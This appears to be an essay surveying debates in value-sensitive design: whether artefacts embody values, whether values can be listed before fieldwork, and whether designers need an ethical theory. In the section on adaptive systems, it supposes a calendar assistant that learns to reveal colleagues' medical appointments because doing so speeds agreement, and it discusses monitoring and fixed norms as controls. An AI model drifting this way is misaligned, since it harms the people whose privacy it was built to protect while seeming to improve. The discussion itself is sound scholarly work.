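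The example makes it very hard to believe engineers are responsible only for whether their products work. But Pitt does not believe this either, since he holds a machine's makers responsible along with its users. He could also maintain that building some things is wrong whatever good might come of it, because an act can be prohibited without the resulting object being evil. Miller has shown that neutrality does not follow from Pitt's arguments, and that one can often infer designers' values from what they made. He has not explained what it takes for those values to be in the object as well as in the designers.

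### Values that designers put into an artefact

Van de Poel and Peter Kroes offer such an explanation in another chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's volume. It relies on the idea that if something is valuable in a certain respect, people have reasons to respond to it positively, for example to admire a painting because it is beautiful. Van de Poel relies on the same idea when he says that values are what people have reason to value. He and Kroes leave open whether things are valuable because people have such reasons, or people have the reasons because things are valuable.

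A reason to treat something well does not prove that it is valuable. If you have promised to give a friend a vase tomorrow, you have a reason to protect it from thieves tonight, even if it is ugly and worthless. The reason comes from your promise, not from the vase. Philosophers call this the "wrong kind of reasons" problem. So anyone who claims that an artefact embodies a value has to find a reason that comes from the artefact itself.

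Van de Poel and Kroes think an artefact needs more than usefulness to carry a value. A sharp knife gives you a reason to use it only if you already have a reason to cut something, and merely wanting to cut something is not such a reason. They therefore ask whether an artefact can have final value, that is, be valuable for its own sake. This value may still depend on the object's relation to other things, as a wedding ring may be precious because it belonged to your mother. But the ring does not refute the view that technology is value-neutral, because its value does not depend on how the jeweller designed it.

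A sea dike is a better example. Miller quotes their argument that a dike's function, protection from flooding, can hardly be distinguished from the value for which people build dikes, safety from flooding. A knife's function, cutting, is easy to separate from the health or enjoyment that a meal may bring. One could object that this contrast depends on how the dike's function is described. If its function is to hold back water, whether it makes anyone safer depends on who lives behind it, and its function and value seem easier to separate, as they are for the knife.

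Under their general definition, which does not depend on the contrast, an artefact embodies a value if its designed properties can, in appropriate circumstances, contribute to that value because its designers designed it for that value. The table applies this definition to the dike and three cases Van de Poel discussed later.

| Artefact | Value or harm | Did the designers aim at it? | Can using the artefact bring it about? | Does the artefact embody it? |
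|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea dike | Safety from flooding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bread knife | Killing | No | Yes, through misuse | No |
| Badly designed pacemaker | Well-being | Yes | No | No |
| Recommender system | Disrespect and untruth | No | Yes, regularly | No |

The dike and the pacemaker show why the definition needs both conditions. A faulty pacemaker is not good for anyone, even if its designers meant well. The bread knife shows why Van de Poel wants to keep the designers' intentions in the definition. The recommender system, software that chooses what to show people online, is the awkward case. Its designers only wanted to serve their customers, but it regularly leads people to see little except opinions they already share. Many critics would say that this harm is part of the system, but under the definition it is not, because the designers did not intend it.

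The same cases illustrate the difference between intended, embodied and realised value. The intended value is what the designers aim for, the embodied value is what the artefact serves by design when people use it properly, and the realised value is what actually results. Someone who judges a product by its designers' intentions, or by a single result, may be relying on the wrong kind of reason. For example, a self-driving car that kills several people in one accident may still be safe, because misuse or very unusual circumstances may have caused the accident. The embodied value is more informative, and engineers can assess it before anyone uses the product.

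The distinction also helps people decide what to change when results disappoint. Suppose the factory's tracker was meant to protect workers' health, but managers use it to find and dismiss slow workers. If the tracker protects health when used as instructed, the firm should change how managers use it. If the instructions include comparing workers' speeds, the firm should change the design. If nobody had thought about dismissals, the designers should add fair treatment to the values they aim for.

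Engineers can therefore promise more on Van de Poel and Kroes's account than on Pitt's. They can say that the tracker serves workers' health by design, provided that the buyer uses it properly, but they cannot promise that the buyer will do so.

If a harmful purpose is treated in the same way as a value, the low bridges embody racial exclusion only if Moses built them to exclude people. Joerges's doubts about the two interviews are therefore crucial. If Moses was only following the usual rules for parkways, the bridges do not embody racial exclusion, regardless of how many people they kept from the beach.

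### Klenk's affordances

The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks it is a mistake to rely so heavily on designers' intentions, partly because they are hard to know. Designers might make part of a product from wood because it is cheap, local, safe or pleasant to touch, and nobody can tell which by looking at it. Design documents help, but Tollon, who accepts Klenk's criticism, explains why they are not enough. One engineer may copy another's device exactly but intend it for a different purpose. The two devices would then embody different values, although nobody could tell them apart by examining them. When several designers work on one product, they may also disagree about its purpose.

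The other objection, which Klenk calls "original sin", is that intentions belong to the past. If they determine which value an artefact embodies, the artefact can lose that value by breaking but can never acquire a different one. That implication seems wrong because people often find new purposes for old things. Some, for instance, came to use portable cassette players to listen to religious sermons.

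Klenk starts instead from affordances, the actions that an artefact makes possible or more likely for certain users in certain circumstances. The psychologist James Gibson invented the word to describe what an environment offers an animal. For example, a flat, firm surface at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but may be too high for a small child.

According to Klenk, an artefact embodies a positive value if and only if it affords some group of people, in certain conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome. It embodies a negative value if there is reason to oppose the ability. An AK-47 makes killing easy, so it embodies a negative value whatever its inventor intended. Klenk keeps the connection Van de Poel and Kroes draw between values and reasons but leaves designers' intentions out of the account.

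Klenk also answers those who think that value lies only in use. An affordance exists even when nobody uses it, as with an empty chair that people could sit on. He compares this to colour. A tomato in a dark cupboard is still red, because it would look red to a normal observer in normal light.

Assessing the low bridges in this way requires information about bus routes and traffic rules, but hardly any about Moses's life. As long as the law banned buses from the parkways, higher bridges would not have enabled bus passengers to travel on those roads. If the state had lifted the ban, the low bridges would still have kept bus passengers out, even if Moses had not been prejudiced.

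The difficulty is that almost any object can be used for almost anything. Klenk mentions a comic film in which a murderer takes years to kill his victim with a spoon. Klenk would avoid concluding that spoons are as bad as rifles by asking how many people gain an ability from the artefact, how likely they are to succeed if they try, and how normal the circumstances are.

These questions settle the case of the spoon, but the bread knife is harder. Most adults could kill someone with a bread knife in an ordinary kitchen. Klenk can reply that the knife also makes it easy to slice bread, which people do far more often. But somebody then has to weigh these abilities against each other and decide what counts as normal. Klenk admits that there is little hope of defining "normal" without making value judgements, and he expects people's practical interests to settle its meaning in each case. His account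 avoids having to guess what designers were thinking, but it still requires moral judgement.

On this account, a designer can promise what particular people will be able to do in particular conditions, and an outsider can check. For example, the makers of an office calendar could ask fifty new employees to hide a medical appointment and count how many succeed. The founders' interactional theory also concerns how features and users' goals combine, but Klenk's version makes it easier to say in advance what to measure. The test would not show whether employees ought to be able to hide their appointments.

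### Misuse and redesign

Van de Poel objects that if designers' intentions are left out, artefacts would embody far too many values. People can misuse almost anything, and every harm that misuse might cause would count against the artefact. He prefers to keep intentions in the account and broaden the idea of who counts as a designer.

Van de Poel draws on the work of Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, who regard an artefact as a physical object together with a use plan, which describes how to use the object to achieve a goal. People who follow the instructions on a cassette player are just using it. Someone who props a door open with it departs from the plan, but doesn't change how anyone else uses it. Preachers who work out how to spread sermons on cassette and teach their followers to do the same have created a new use plan. Van de Poel counts this as redesign, even if the machine itself is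 unchanged, so an artefact can come to embody a new value long after it was made.

This is a good answer to the objection that embodied values could never change. It also makes the two identical devices less puzzling, because they may come with different use plans, and buyers can learn a use plan from a manual more easily than they can learn what an engineer intended. But it doesn't help when the manual leaves out a purpose, and if Moses did want to keep buses out, he had good reason to tell very few people.

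Van de Poel applies the same idea to the recommender system. Its designers may not have intended the harm, but once it happens regularly, lack of intent is no longer a good enough excuse, and they have an obligation to redesign the system to serve the opposite, positive value. Until they do, Van de Poel would say that the system fails to embody certain positive values rather than that it embodies disrespect and untruth.

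People who use the system may see no real difference between saying that it "fails to embody truth" and saying that it "embodies untruth", but the first sounds much milder, which favours the company. Under Klenk's account, a critic with good evidence of what the system does to people can condemn it on the day it appears, without waiting for the harm to become a pattern that the company can no longer ignore.

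The two accounts are more compatible than this suggests, and Klenk accepts that both affordances and intentions might give an artefact its value. Intentions matter most when people want to know whom to blame, since designing a bridge to exclude people is worse than designing one that excludes them by accident. Affordances matter more to someone who needs to reach the beach or decide whether the city should rebuild the bridge.

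### The strength of an affordance

Klenk's affordances concern what people can do if they try, but designers also influence what people try to do. Tollon gives the example of workplace pensions in Britain, where employees used to have to opt in but were later enrolled unless they opted out. They could join or stay out under both arrangements, so a list of the available actions would not show the effect of the change. According to Tollon, the change raised participation among eligible private-sector workers by 37%.

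Tollon therefore proposes to grade affordances by their force, from those that invite an action to those that demand it, using psychological research on biases in decision-making. His example is less convincing than the pensions one. He argues that an AK-47 demands lethal use more strongly than a small handgun does, because its designers wanted it to be as lethal as possible, while a handgun might be meant only for self-defence. This reintroduces designers' intentions, which Klenk wanted to do without. Tollon could have made the same point by comparing the two weapons' rates of fire.

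His other amendment concerns what an affordance means to the person who encounters it. A path through a forest may be a way out for one walker and the way home for another. Anyone can drink a glass of water, but it attracts people who are thirsty. Every employee in an office may have the same calendar button for hiding an appointment, but those whose manager finds hidden entries suspicious may never dare to use it. Testing only whether people could find the button would make the calendar seem more private than it is.

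Tollon's version is more realistic than Klenk's, but it makes designers' promises about a product's effects harder to keep. Designers can measure how a default affects a large group, but they cannot know every user's history and worries. They can therefore promise an effect only on most people like those they tested.

### Systems that adapt

In 2020 Van de Poel extended his account to AI systems that, unlike a dike or a bridge, can change how they behave in response to what happens around them, without wearing out or being altered by somebody. He explains in conceptual terms what it would mean for such a system to embody a value and how it could stop doing so, but does not measure how often this happens.

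He treats an AI system as a sociotechnical system, one that needs people and social rules as well as equipment to work. Rules can embody values too. The Dutch rule that cars must drive on the right embodies traffic safety, because its makers designed it for safety and it makes the roads safer when drivers follow it. AI systems also contain artificial agents, which are programs or robots that act without step-by-step instructions and can adapt, and technical norms, which are rules in computer code that regulate these agents.

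For Van de Poel, a system embodies a value if it serves that value when people and programs follow the relevant rules, and does so because of parts that somebody designed for that purpose. Not every part has to serve the value, because nobody designs a large system of this kind all at once. A designer can therefore build a value into an existing system by changing a single part, which may well be a rule. But it can be hard to show that one part among hundreds caused a good result.

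Adaptation creates a new problem, because an artefact that adapts can lose a value it was designed to embody. Imagine an office calendar assistant that arranges meetings. Its designers wanted to protect privacy, so at first it tells colleagues only that someone is busy. But it also learns which replies lead to a quick agreement, and colleagues give way sooner when they know the reason. After a few months it is telling them about medical appointments. The designers' intentions and the instructions have not changed, but normal use of the assistant no longer protects privacy. Van de Poel says that an agent like this has "disembodied" the value.

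The loss could be hard to notice. When a dike starts to leak, everyone agrees that something is wrong, but the assistant may seem to be improving because it arranges meetings faster every month. Adaptation can also help preserve a value. The same assistant might learn to recognise a new clinic's name and hide appointments there without being told to.

Some agents acquire all their values from their surroundings. In Van de Poel's view, these agents embody no values at first, because no designer has built any in, and they may pick up bad values as easily as good ones. In Klenk's simpler account, an agent embodies at any moment whatever values belong to the abilities it then gives people. But this account leaves out the fact, included in Van de Poel's, that the assistant's designers had built in a protection and then allowed it to disappear.

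Van de Poel suggests that designers can restrict how an agent adapts, watch the results and redesign the system when necessary, and that they should make sure people can keep control of it. He also thinks researchers have concentrated too much on giving values to the agents and have neglected the technical norms around them. Designers could make some of these norms impossible for the system to change, such as one forbidding the assistant to reveal why someone is absent without that person's permission.

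A fixed norm is easier to inspect than habits the assistant has learned, but it cannot allow for circumstances its writers did not foresee. If an employee were unconscious in hospital, the assistant would still withhold their location from a worried colleague. Someone has to be available to make an exception, and someone has to keep checking the assistant's answers long after the firm has bought it.

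Unlike the builders of a dike, the makers of an adaptive system therefore cannot promise that it will keep serving a value as long as people use and maintain it properly. They can promise that certain rules will stay fixed, and that particular people will monitor the results and correct the system when it goes wrong. Even Pitt could accept such a promise, because it is mostly about what people will do.

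## Whether values can be listed before studying the people concerned

Some researchers want designers to study people's lives before naming the values a technology should protect, because a rule fixed in advance protects only a value that the designers thought of. For example, a team might protect privacy by forbidding a calendar assistant to say why someone is absent, then learn too late that the staff cared more about something else.

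### The case against starting with a list

*Values as Lived Experience* (2009), by Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche, makes the best-known case for studying the people concerned before listing their values. They shared the aim of value-sensitive design's founders, to design for human values, but objected to the list of twelve values that Friedman and Kahn published in 2003 and to the method that went with it.

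Critics of listing values in advance thought that a list steers researchers' attention. Suppose a woman in a homeless shelter says in an interview that she switches her phone off in the evenings. An interviewer who came to ask about privacy may take this to mean that she doesn't want people to reach her, when in fact she is saving the battery because the shelter has nowhere to charge it. The team planned the interview as a check on its ideas, but those ideas influenced how the interviewer understood her answer.

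A list also favours values that researchers already know. Friedman, Kahn and Borning opened an early account of their method by listing values that other researchers had studied, including privacy, property, autonomy and trust, with citations for each. This is a sensible way to introduce a new method to colleagues, but listing values because they have been studied can lead researchers to keep studying the same ones. Such a list is most likely to omit the values of people whom researchers seldom meet.

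Le Dantec and colleagues also complained that the method says too little about how to study people. The founders let designers use any social science technique, which doesn't help a team choose one that will uncover values it hasn't thought of. The founders also usually describe the conceptual investigation first, so a team that follows their description chooses and defines its values before meeting the people concerned. Le Dantec and colleagues proposed starting with empirical work, so that the values would come from what people do and say.

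### Talking about photographs

Le Dantec and colleagues recommended photo elicitation, in which the researcher builds an interview around photographs, often ones the participant has taken. The participant explains what is in a picture and why it matters, and the researcher asks further questions about it. They liked it for "shifting the power dynamic towards the participants", who largely decide what the conversation will be about. They supported their argument with three studies, one of them with homeless people in a large American city.

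The homeless participants photographed their daily lives and then discussed the pictures. The technologies that affected them ranged from mobile phones to bus passes. Designers would probably have thought to ask about phones, but few would have counted a bus pass as a technology, even though someone without a home may need one to reach a shelter, a job interview or a relative. Participants can bring up a bus pass by photographing it, without having to know what the researcher is interested in.

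Le Dantec and Keith Edwards's first paper on homeless people's views of technology, published in 2008, was called *Designs on Dignity*. Dignity has no entry of its own in the founders' table, although human welfare and courtesy cover parts of it. Friedman had named human dignity as a broad concern in 1999, so its absence illustrates how a shorter list, drawn up for practical use, can leave out something its makers care about.

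Photographs also have limits, because people can photograph a bus pass more easily than a phone call they never received, and they may leave out whatever embarrasses them. In 2011 Alina Pommeranz and colleagues compared photo-elicitation interviews with a standard questionnaire that Schwartz helped to develop and an exercise in which people labelled photographs. The interviews produced fuller descriptions of values, tied more closely to people's circumstances. But they did not show how those values affected what people did or what they would give up for them, which designers most need to know when values conflict.

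This may be a problem with asking about values at all. *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* analysed interviews with designers about the values in their work. Many justified their values by explaining where they came from, but had difficulty describing how those values influenced their decisions. If professional designers find this hard, a homeless person meeting a researcher for the first time probably will too. The result counts against any method that assumes people already have values they can report on request, whether the interviewer uses a list or a camera.

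Le Dantec and colleagues also began with concepts. Someone had to decide that homeless people were a group worth studying and that the study should concern technology, which Alan Borning and Michael Muller later pointed out was already a conceptual step. The proposal to reverse the order is therefore best read as advice to delay naming the values until after the interviews, since researchers have to make some decisions before then.

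### Couples in long-distance relationships

The list's critics also worry that it reflects the culture of the people who wrote it. Alsheikh, Rode and Lindley (2011), in *(Whose) value-sensitive design*, studied how 11 Arab people used technology in long-distance romantic relationships. They used an ethnographic method, meaning they tried to understand the couples' practices in the participants' own terms. They also used the unfamiliar setting to notice their own assumptions, and drew themes from the material instead of sorting it under headings chosen beforehand.

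Many of their findings resembled earlier research on how Western couples keep up intimacy at a distance. The differences concerned what Arabic culture expects of men and women, and the participants used technology to act out conventional roles. In an earlier paper on the same research, *Understanding online communication through Arab eyes*, Lindley, Rode and Alsheikh (2010) argued that designers had built Western values into the technology, while Arabic values influenced how the couples used and adapted it.

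This is a hard case for the founders' working definition of privacy, which gives each individual a right to decide what others learn about him or her. Imagine a messaging service that shows when someone was last online. A designer who applies the definition will let each user switch this off. But if a couple expect the woman to account for her time and the man to ask about it, she cannot switch it off freely, because doing so may look like an admission of guilt. A designer who had listed "privacy" in advance and provided a setting for it would have missed this expectation.

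The study by Alsheikh and colleagues is evidence against using the list to assume that a team knows what a value involves because it recognises the word. It does not refute the claim that some values are universal. The founders always accepted that people express privacy differently in different places, and eleven people are too few to represent Arabic culture, let alone all cultures. In 2008 David Saab challenged universality more directly by assigning privacy and autonomy to individualist cultures and values such as group cohesion to collectivist ones. If that division holds, privacy and autonomy are not universal, but Saab acknowledged that it needed more evidence.

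They even recommend a kind of list, advising designers to name the values that a project will explicitly support, because otherwise the designers' own values will prevail by default. A list written for one project, after studying the people involved, avoids most of Le Dantec and colleagues' objections. It can still be wrong, but the people it concerns are much better placed to point out the errors.

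### A founder's proposals

Borning helped to found value-sensitive design, so his criticisms of it are hard to dismiss as misunderstanding. In *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012), he and Muller argued that the theory, and sometimes the way its supporters presented it, claimed too much, which discouraged people from using the method. They proposed changes in how researchers treat universal values, lists of values, participants and themselves.

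Borning and Muller warned that people who believe in universal values have sometimes gone on to believe that one group, culture or religion is the keeper of those values and must impose them on everybody else. The founders' appeal to psychological and anthropological evidence does not remove this danger, because people have often justified abuses by citing what they called science. Borning and Muller wanted the method to take no position on whether values are universal and to let each project take and defend its own. This is reasonable for a method meant for many kinds of project, but it leaves the question unanswered, and a team designing one product for the whole world will still have to answer it.

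Borning and Muller were less critical of lists than Le Dantec and colleagues. A list lets a project with little time for interviews draw on what others have learned about similar technologies, and it can remind a team with plenty of time of something it might have overlooked. But they thought readers should know who had written the list, in this case Western, upper-middle-class academics. They also noted that the founders of value-sensitive design had already moved from lists towards looser prompts, such as the *Envisioning Cards*. The pack of 32 cards includes short activities about stakeholders, time, values and how widely a technology might spread, as well as four blank cards for a team's own concerns.

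In their proposal about participants, Borning and Muller recommended quoting people directly, because researchers who summarise an interview may unintentionally attribute their own thoughts to the person interviewed. They also addressed power, asking projects to consider designing with stakeholders and sharing decisions with them. Delft Design for Values (2024) gives another reason to do so. Experts on development projects tend to discount what end users know from practice and from living in a place, which can amount to what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls epistemic injustice, wronging people "in their capacity as a knower". Quotation alone does little to correct this, because the researcher still chooses which sentences to print, and people can be quoted extensively without having influenced the design.

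Borning and Muller's last complaint was that researchers wrote as a disembodied "we", as if anyone would have reached the same conclusions. They asked researchers to describe their backgrounds and values, and to say where these differed from the participants'. In *The future of value sensitive design*, Friedman, Hendry and colleagues (2020) reported that many of Borning and Muller's proposals had become part of the method. For instance, it was now good practice to include a "Researcher Stance" section describing the researchers' background, their relation to the participants and any relevant personal values.

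A stance section helps readers judge a study, but it comes too late to help participants whom the researchers have already misunderstood. The founders are also reporting on their own progress. *From design intentions to critical practice* (Pozzi and Tacq, 2024) still describes value-sensitive design as a method that specifies its intended values as early as possible and then works "top-down" to technical requirements. Either the reforms have not reached everyone who uses the method, or the method is still known for how it worked before them.

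### Values as hypotheses

JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves (2015) argue in *Values as hypotheses* that the real mistake is treating values as a list to build from, even when the people concerned have named those values themselves. Nathan, like Borning, had first-hand knowledge of value-sensitive design, since she had taken her doctorate with its founders.

Some critics object to a two-step way of thinking in which designers first gain a better understanding of values and then apply them. Donia and Shaw, who adopt the name "identify/apply logic" for this approach, observe that the dispute over whether to uncover values by discussion or by fieldwork takes place entirely within it. On this view, Le Dantec and colleagues changed how designers identify values but not how they apply them.

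JafariNaimi and colleagues review several rival accounts of how design is connected with values. Some scholars locate the connection in a product's consequences, others in its makers' intentions or its users' preferences, and others treat values as ideals that a design can only approximate. None of these accounts is settled, yet scholars already urge practitioners to address values in their daily work. According to the University of Washington's *Values as Hypotheses*, the problem with applying a value is that the same value may be both valuable and not valuable in design.

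In 2011, Jill Woelfer and David Hendry described a paper flyer produced by agencies that help homeless young people in an American city. It listed where and when each service was available, and only people who visited the agencies could get one. Putting the flyer online would serve an obvious value, access to information, but abusive parents, pimps and drug dealers could then find out where the young people would be. The young people would also have less reason to visit the agencies and meet adults who might help them. Easier access would therefore be partly good and partly dangerous, and the designers could not have worked out which would matter more from a definition of "access" written beforehand.

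JafariNaimi and colleagues take their alternative from John Dewey, the American pragmatist philosopher, who thought that people should treat moral ideas like scientific ones, as proposals to test by acting on them. A designer starts from a situation that is going wrong and needs action, and uses a value such as access to decide what to try. The designer then tries it, perhaps with a prototype, and sees whether the situation improves. A bad result can be evidence that the design is wrong, that the designer misunderstood the value, or that the situation called for a different value. On this account, people learn what a value is worth by using it, and values are neither unchangeable truths nor the preferences of a group. Boenink and Kudina (2020), in *Values in responsible research and innovation*, likewise want scholars to study values as practices instead of treating them as entities.

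The founders sometimes work in much this way. A pragmatist would say that when they added minimal distraction to their criteria in the cookie project, they had tested a hypothesis about consent and revised it. But they never treated informed consent itself as open to revision. If users had kept clicking without reading, a pragmatist team could have concluded that consent was the wrong value for the problem and that browsers should block the worst cookies.

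Scientists usually know what would count against a hypothesis, but it is less clear what would count against a value. If the test is whether people are satisfied with the outcome, the theory is again treating values as preferences. If the test is whether the outcome is just or kind, the designer already needs an idea of justice or kindness to judge it. A pragmatist can reply that people may use one value to test another and revise the first later, as scientists rely on a thermometer in one experiment and check it in the next. This is a good reply, but it means that designers must take some values for granted in every project. The pragmatist then differs from the founders in taking no value for granted permanently.

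Some tests are also too dangerous to carry out, such as putting the flyer online to find out whether pimps will read it. Woelfer and Hendry instead imagined the consequences in a written scenario. Dewey allowed for this, describing moral deliberation as rehearsing different courses of action in imagination. But the more testing designers do in their heads, the more a hypothesis about values resembles the founders' conceptual investigation.

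### Replies from the method's defenders

Defenders of the list can argue that researchers without one also have assumptions, which are harder to notice because nobody has written them down. With the list, a reader can check an interview report against the thirteen published values and see what the interviewer was inclined to look for. This is a better argument than repeating that the founders offered the list as a prompt. That reply addresses the objection that the list is incomplete, but not the objection that it steers attention, because prompts are meant to steer attention.

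Janet Davis's 2009 comparison of two systems for sharing knowledge within organisations gives some evidence that naming values early can help. The designers of BlueReach thought of reputation only as a motive, since people who give useful answers gain respect. The designers of CodeCOOP, who used value-sensitive design, also considered how people might lose respect, for example by asking a silly question. They studied this risk, along with privacy, trust and awareness, before they built the system, and people apparently took to it. BlueReach had a disappointing launch, and its designers learned only afterwards that people had stayed away because they feared for their reputations. The comparison was not an experiment, since the two projects took place in different organisations. CodeCOOP's success also depended on early surveys, although the team knew what to ask in them because it had already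 thought about reputation.

The founders also deny that their three investigations have a fixed order, and many projects mix them so thoroughly that they are hard to separate. The team behind GoBraille, software that helps blind people find bus stops and identify their buses, started by listing stakeholders and then interviewed blind and deaf-blind passengers. When the team realised how little it understood about deaf-blind people, it designed a version with a deaf-blind passenger. Le Dantec and colleagues' criticism applies more to a rigid reading of the method than to this project.

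Woelfer, Hendry, Friedman and their colleagues took a middle course by choosing safety as their subject in advance but leaving its meaning open. They asked 19 homeless young people, four service providers and two police officers about it, and had them draw sketches. This approach will reveal whether a police officer and a homeless teenager mean different things by "safety", but not whether the teenager would rather have talked about something else.

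The complaint about missing guidance was fair in 2009 but is less so now. Friedman listed fourteen methods in a 2012 lecture, though published descriptions of some were hard to find at the time. The 2017 survey by Friedman and colleagues covers all fourteen and works through one, the value scenario, in detail.

Defenders of a list can also reply that the values people live by may be unjust, an objection that better fieldwork cannot answer. If Alsheikh and colleagues' participants used technology to maintain conventional roles for men and women, designing for those roles may make them harder to escape, and the person who most wants to escape may be the least able to tell an interviewer. If autonomy is on the list, the designer at least has to ask about it. Critics can answer that outsiders who promote autonomy in other people's relationships have often done harm, which is Borning and Muller's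 worry about universal values. Both dangers are real, and a designer cannot learn from fieldwork which is greater in a particular case.

### Disputes about procedure and about values

Le Dantec and colleagues would have little left to object to if every team interviewed people before naming any values, consulted a list afterwards to see what they had missed, quoted their participants and described themselves. The founders of value-sensitive design would give up nothing essential by accepting these steps. Researchers could test whether this order works better than another. For example, two teams could study the same shelter, one with a list and one without, and residents could judge which team had understood them better.

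Evidence could also show whether people everywhere hold certain values, but a practice could be right or wrong regardless of how many societies accept it.

The other disputes are about what values are, and they would remain even if everyone agreed on procedure. Followers of Dewey would still say that the teams had only collected hypotheses, and that a value confirmed in one shelter might fail in the next. Those who think people have reasons to care about autonomy even if they don't would still not accept a well-documented local value as final. Both groups deny that an accurate report of what people care about is enough. Le Dantec and colleagues' fieldwork gives both better evidence to work with, but it cannot settle their disagreement.

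### Hire scooters in Melbourne

*Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (Kegalle, Salim and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for services that use people's location and affect the places they share, such as holiday rentals, food delivery and hire scooters. It cites Le Dantec and colleagues' proposal to put fieldwork first and Borning and Muller's criticisms, but keeps the order of conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. This gives some idea of how far practice has changed, although one case cannot represent the whole field.

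Their conceptual investigation, however, relied heavily on local facts. They read news stories, policy documents and accident reports and analysed three months of trips to find out whom electric hire scooters affected in Melbourne. Most trips started and ended within 10 metres of a footpath. Fewer started and ended that close to a cycle lane, and few did so near offices, businesses or public transport stops. The researchers therefore gave priority to pedestrians, cyclists and the local councils that regulated the scooters.

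They then interviewed six scooter riders, six pedestrians, six cyclists, four council representatives and one employee of a scooter company. They asked interviewees to describe their last encounter with a scooter, including where it happened and how each person reacted, rather than whether they valued safety. One cyclist complained that scooter riders do not signal by hand before turning, as cyclists do. Riders explained that a scooter becomes unstable when they take a hand off the handlebar. The failure to signal, which had looked like bad manners, was partly a fault in the vehicle, and Kegalle and colleagues proposed built-in indicators.

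The company supplied shared helmets because the law required them. The cyclist who complained about signalling also disliked these helmets because they hung outdoors and might be dirty. Another cyclist preferred cycling because it provided daily exercise. All of this could fit under "human welfare" in the founders' table, but a team that had written down only that term would not have known about the hand signals, the helmets or the exercise, and an engineer needs these details to know what to change.

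How often people come near a scooter is a poor guide to how much it could harm them, so it is a weak basis for choosing stakeholders. One pedestrian described coming home late and finding scooters lying where they made it hard to cross. This could be much worse for someone who is blind or uses a wheelchair, even if it rarely happens. All six pedestrians in the study were under 35. The researchers believe they would have missed some groups, such as residents near busy parking spots, if they had not paid attention to shared space. However, they did not compare their approach with an ordinary stakeholder analysis, which might have found the same people.

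The study follows Borning and Muller's proposals only in part. It quotes participants at length, and the researchers sent participants their transcripts to check. The researchers acknowledge that their own perspectives influenced the findings, but do not describe those perspectives. They also devised the improvements themselves, leaving design with stakeholders to future work. These improvements include brighter lights, marked parking places and software that warns riders who stray onto a footpath.

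Nobody has built or tested these designs as part of the project, and Melbourne banned hire scooters in 2024. A follower of Dewey would therefore still treat the study's values as hypotheses. Riders, cyclists and pedestrians all said they wanted to be safe, but a scooter that automatically slows down on a footpath might protect the pedestrian and throw the rider. The researchers would have to test one carefully on the street to find out what safety requires there.

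## Whether stakeholders' values are enough without an ethical theory

Several philosophers think that value-sensitive design needs an ethical theory, a general account of what makes actions or outcomes right, because a team needs a way to judge the values it finds. Interviews reveal what people value, but a design perhaps ought to serve something else. Interviews therefore cannot settle, for a self-slowing scooter, how many bruised riders are acceptable to prevent one pedestrian's broken hip. A street test cannot settle this either, though it could measure how often the scooter throws its rider and how often it spares a pedestrian.

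In 2026, *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, a paper on assistive technologies for older adults, raised the objection again. It accepted that the method suits designers who want to work closely with users, but argued that this reliance on users leaves the method poorly equipped to tell "defensible ethical values from user preferences".

### From interviews to norms and trade-offs

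The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits set out the objection in detail in a 2010 article, *What Values in Design?* Her first complaint is that value-sensitive design has no clear method for deciding whom to study as stakeholders. If a project interviews the wrong people, it will identify the wrong values, however careful the interviews are. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* (Cenci and Cawthorne, 2020) cites a review by Till Winkler and Sarah Spiekermann which found that many projects do identify their stakeholders inaccurately.

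Next, the team has to turn its findings into norms. Suppose that eighty out of a hundred riders want scooters to keep their full speed on footpaths. If the team follows their wishes, it makes the move from "is" to "ought" that Hume complained about. If it overrules them based on its own idea of safety, the purpose of the interviews is unclear. The founders tell teams to combine conceptual and empirical work, but Manders-Huits finds it unclear how the two fit together. *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (Jacobs and Huldtgren, 2018) quotes her complaint that the method cannot separate "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims".

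Stakeholders' values are also not enough when they conflict. A team can assign weights or thresholds to the values, but someone has to justify the numbers. The stakeholders' views are not enough to justify them, because the stakeholders disagree. Manders-Huits concludes that nobody can evaluate a technology morally without an explicit and justified ethical starting point.

The founders of value-sensitive design can partly answer this criticism by pointing to the values that a project explicitly supports, such as fairness in the city simulation UrbanSim. Manders-Huits can still ask why the team chose fairness over, say, economic growth. If the team chose fairness because most people care about it, the team is again only reporting what people value.

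Her alternative is value-conscious design, in which the team states its moral stance and the values the product should serve at the outset. Manders-Huits and Zimmer (2009), in *Values and Pragmatic Action*, had already reported on two attempts to bring this kind of thinking into technical teams. They recommend giving each team a values advocate. As Donia and Shaw describe the role, the advocate discovers and clarifies values and deliberately builds them into the design, even where they conflict with something else.

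An advocate on the scooter project might declare at the start that nobody should risk injury for someone else's convenience. That would be a good reason to refuse the eighty riders, but it would not help with the automatic brake, which exposes one person to injury to protect another. The designers also choose which stance to adopt. Manders-Huits and Zimmer count the justification of a framework of values among the unsolved challenges, so under value-conscious design outsiders can learn which values a team started with but have little assurance that they were the right ones.

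### Principles between theory and case

Naomi Jacobs, a philosopher at Eindhoven, and Alina Huldtgren try to supply the justification. Huldtgren knew the method well, having co-authored the 2013 version of its founders' main chapter. She and Jacobs ask what kind of ethical theory a design team could use.

In their view, the major theories of moral philosophy are too abstract. Under utilitarianism, people should produce the most well-being overall, while Immanuel Kant held that they should act only on principles they could will as universal laws. A competent utilitarian could defend the automatic brake or reject it, depending on how she estimates the injuries.

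Other philosophers reason from cases. They would compare the scooter with a case people already agree on, perhaps speed limiters on mobility scooters. The comparison works only if the two cases are alike in morally relevant ways, and saying which ways are relevant means stating a principle. Jacobs and Huldtgren object that reasoning from cases hides this principle, which makes the result hard to justify in public.

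They therefore recommend a mid-level theory, which is a small group of principles for a particular field. The best-known example comes from medical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Each principle is binding unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation. To apply a principle, the team specifies who should act on it, and where, when and how. "Avoid harm" might become "A scooter on a footpath should go slowly enough for a pedestrian to step aside," which is close to a requirement an engineer can build to. When two specified principles conflict, the team has to weigh them.

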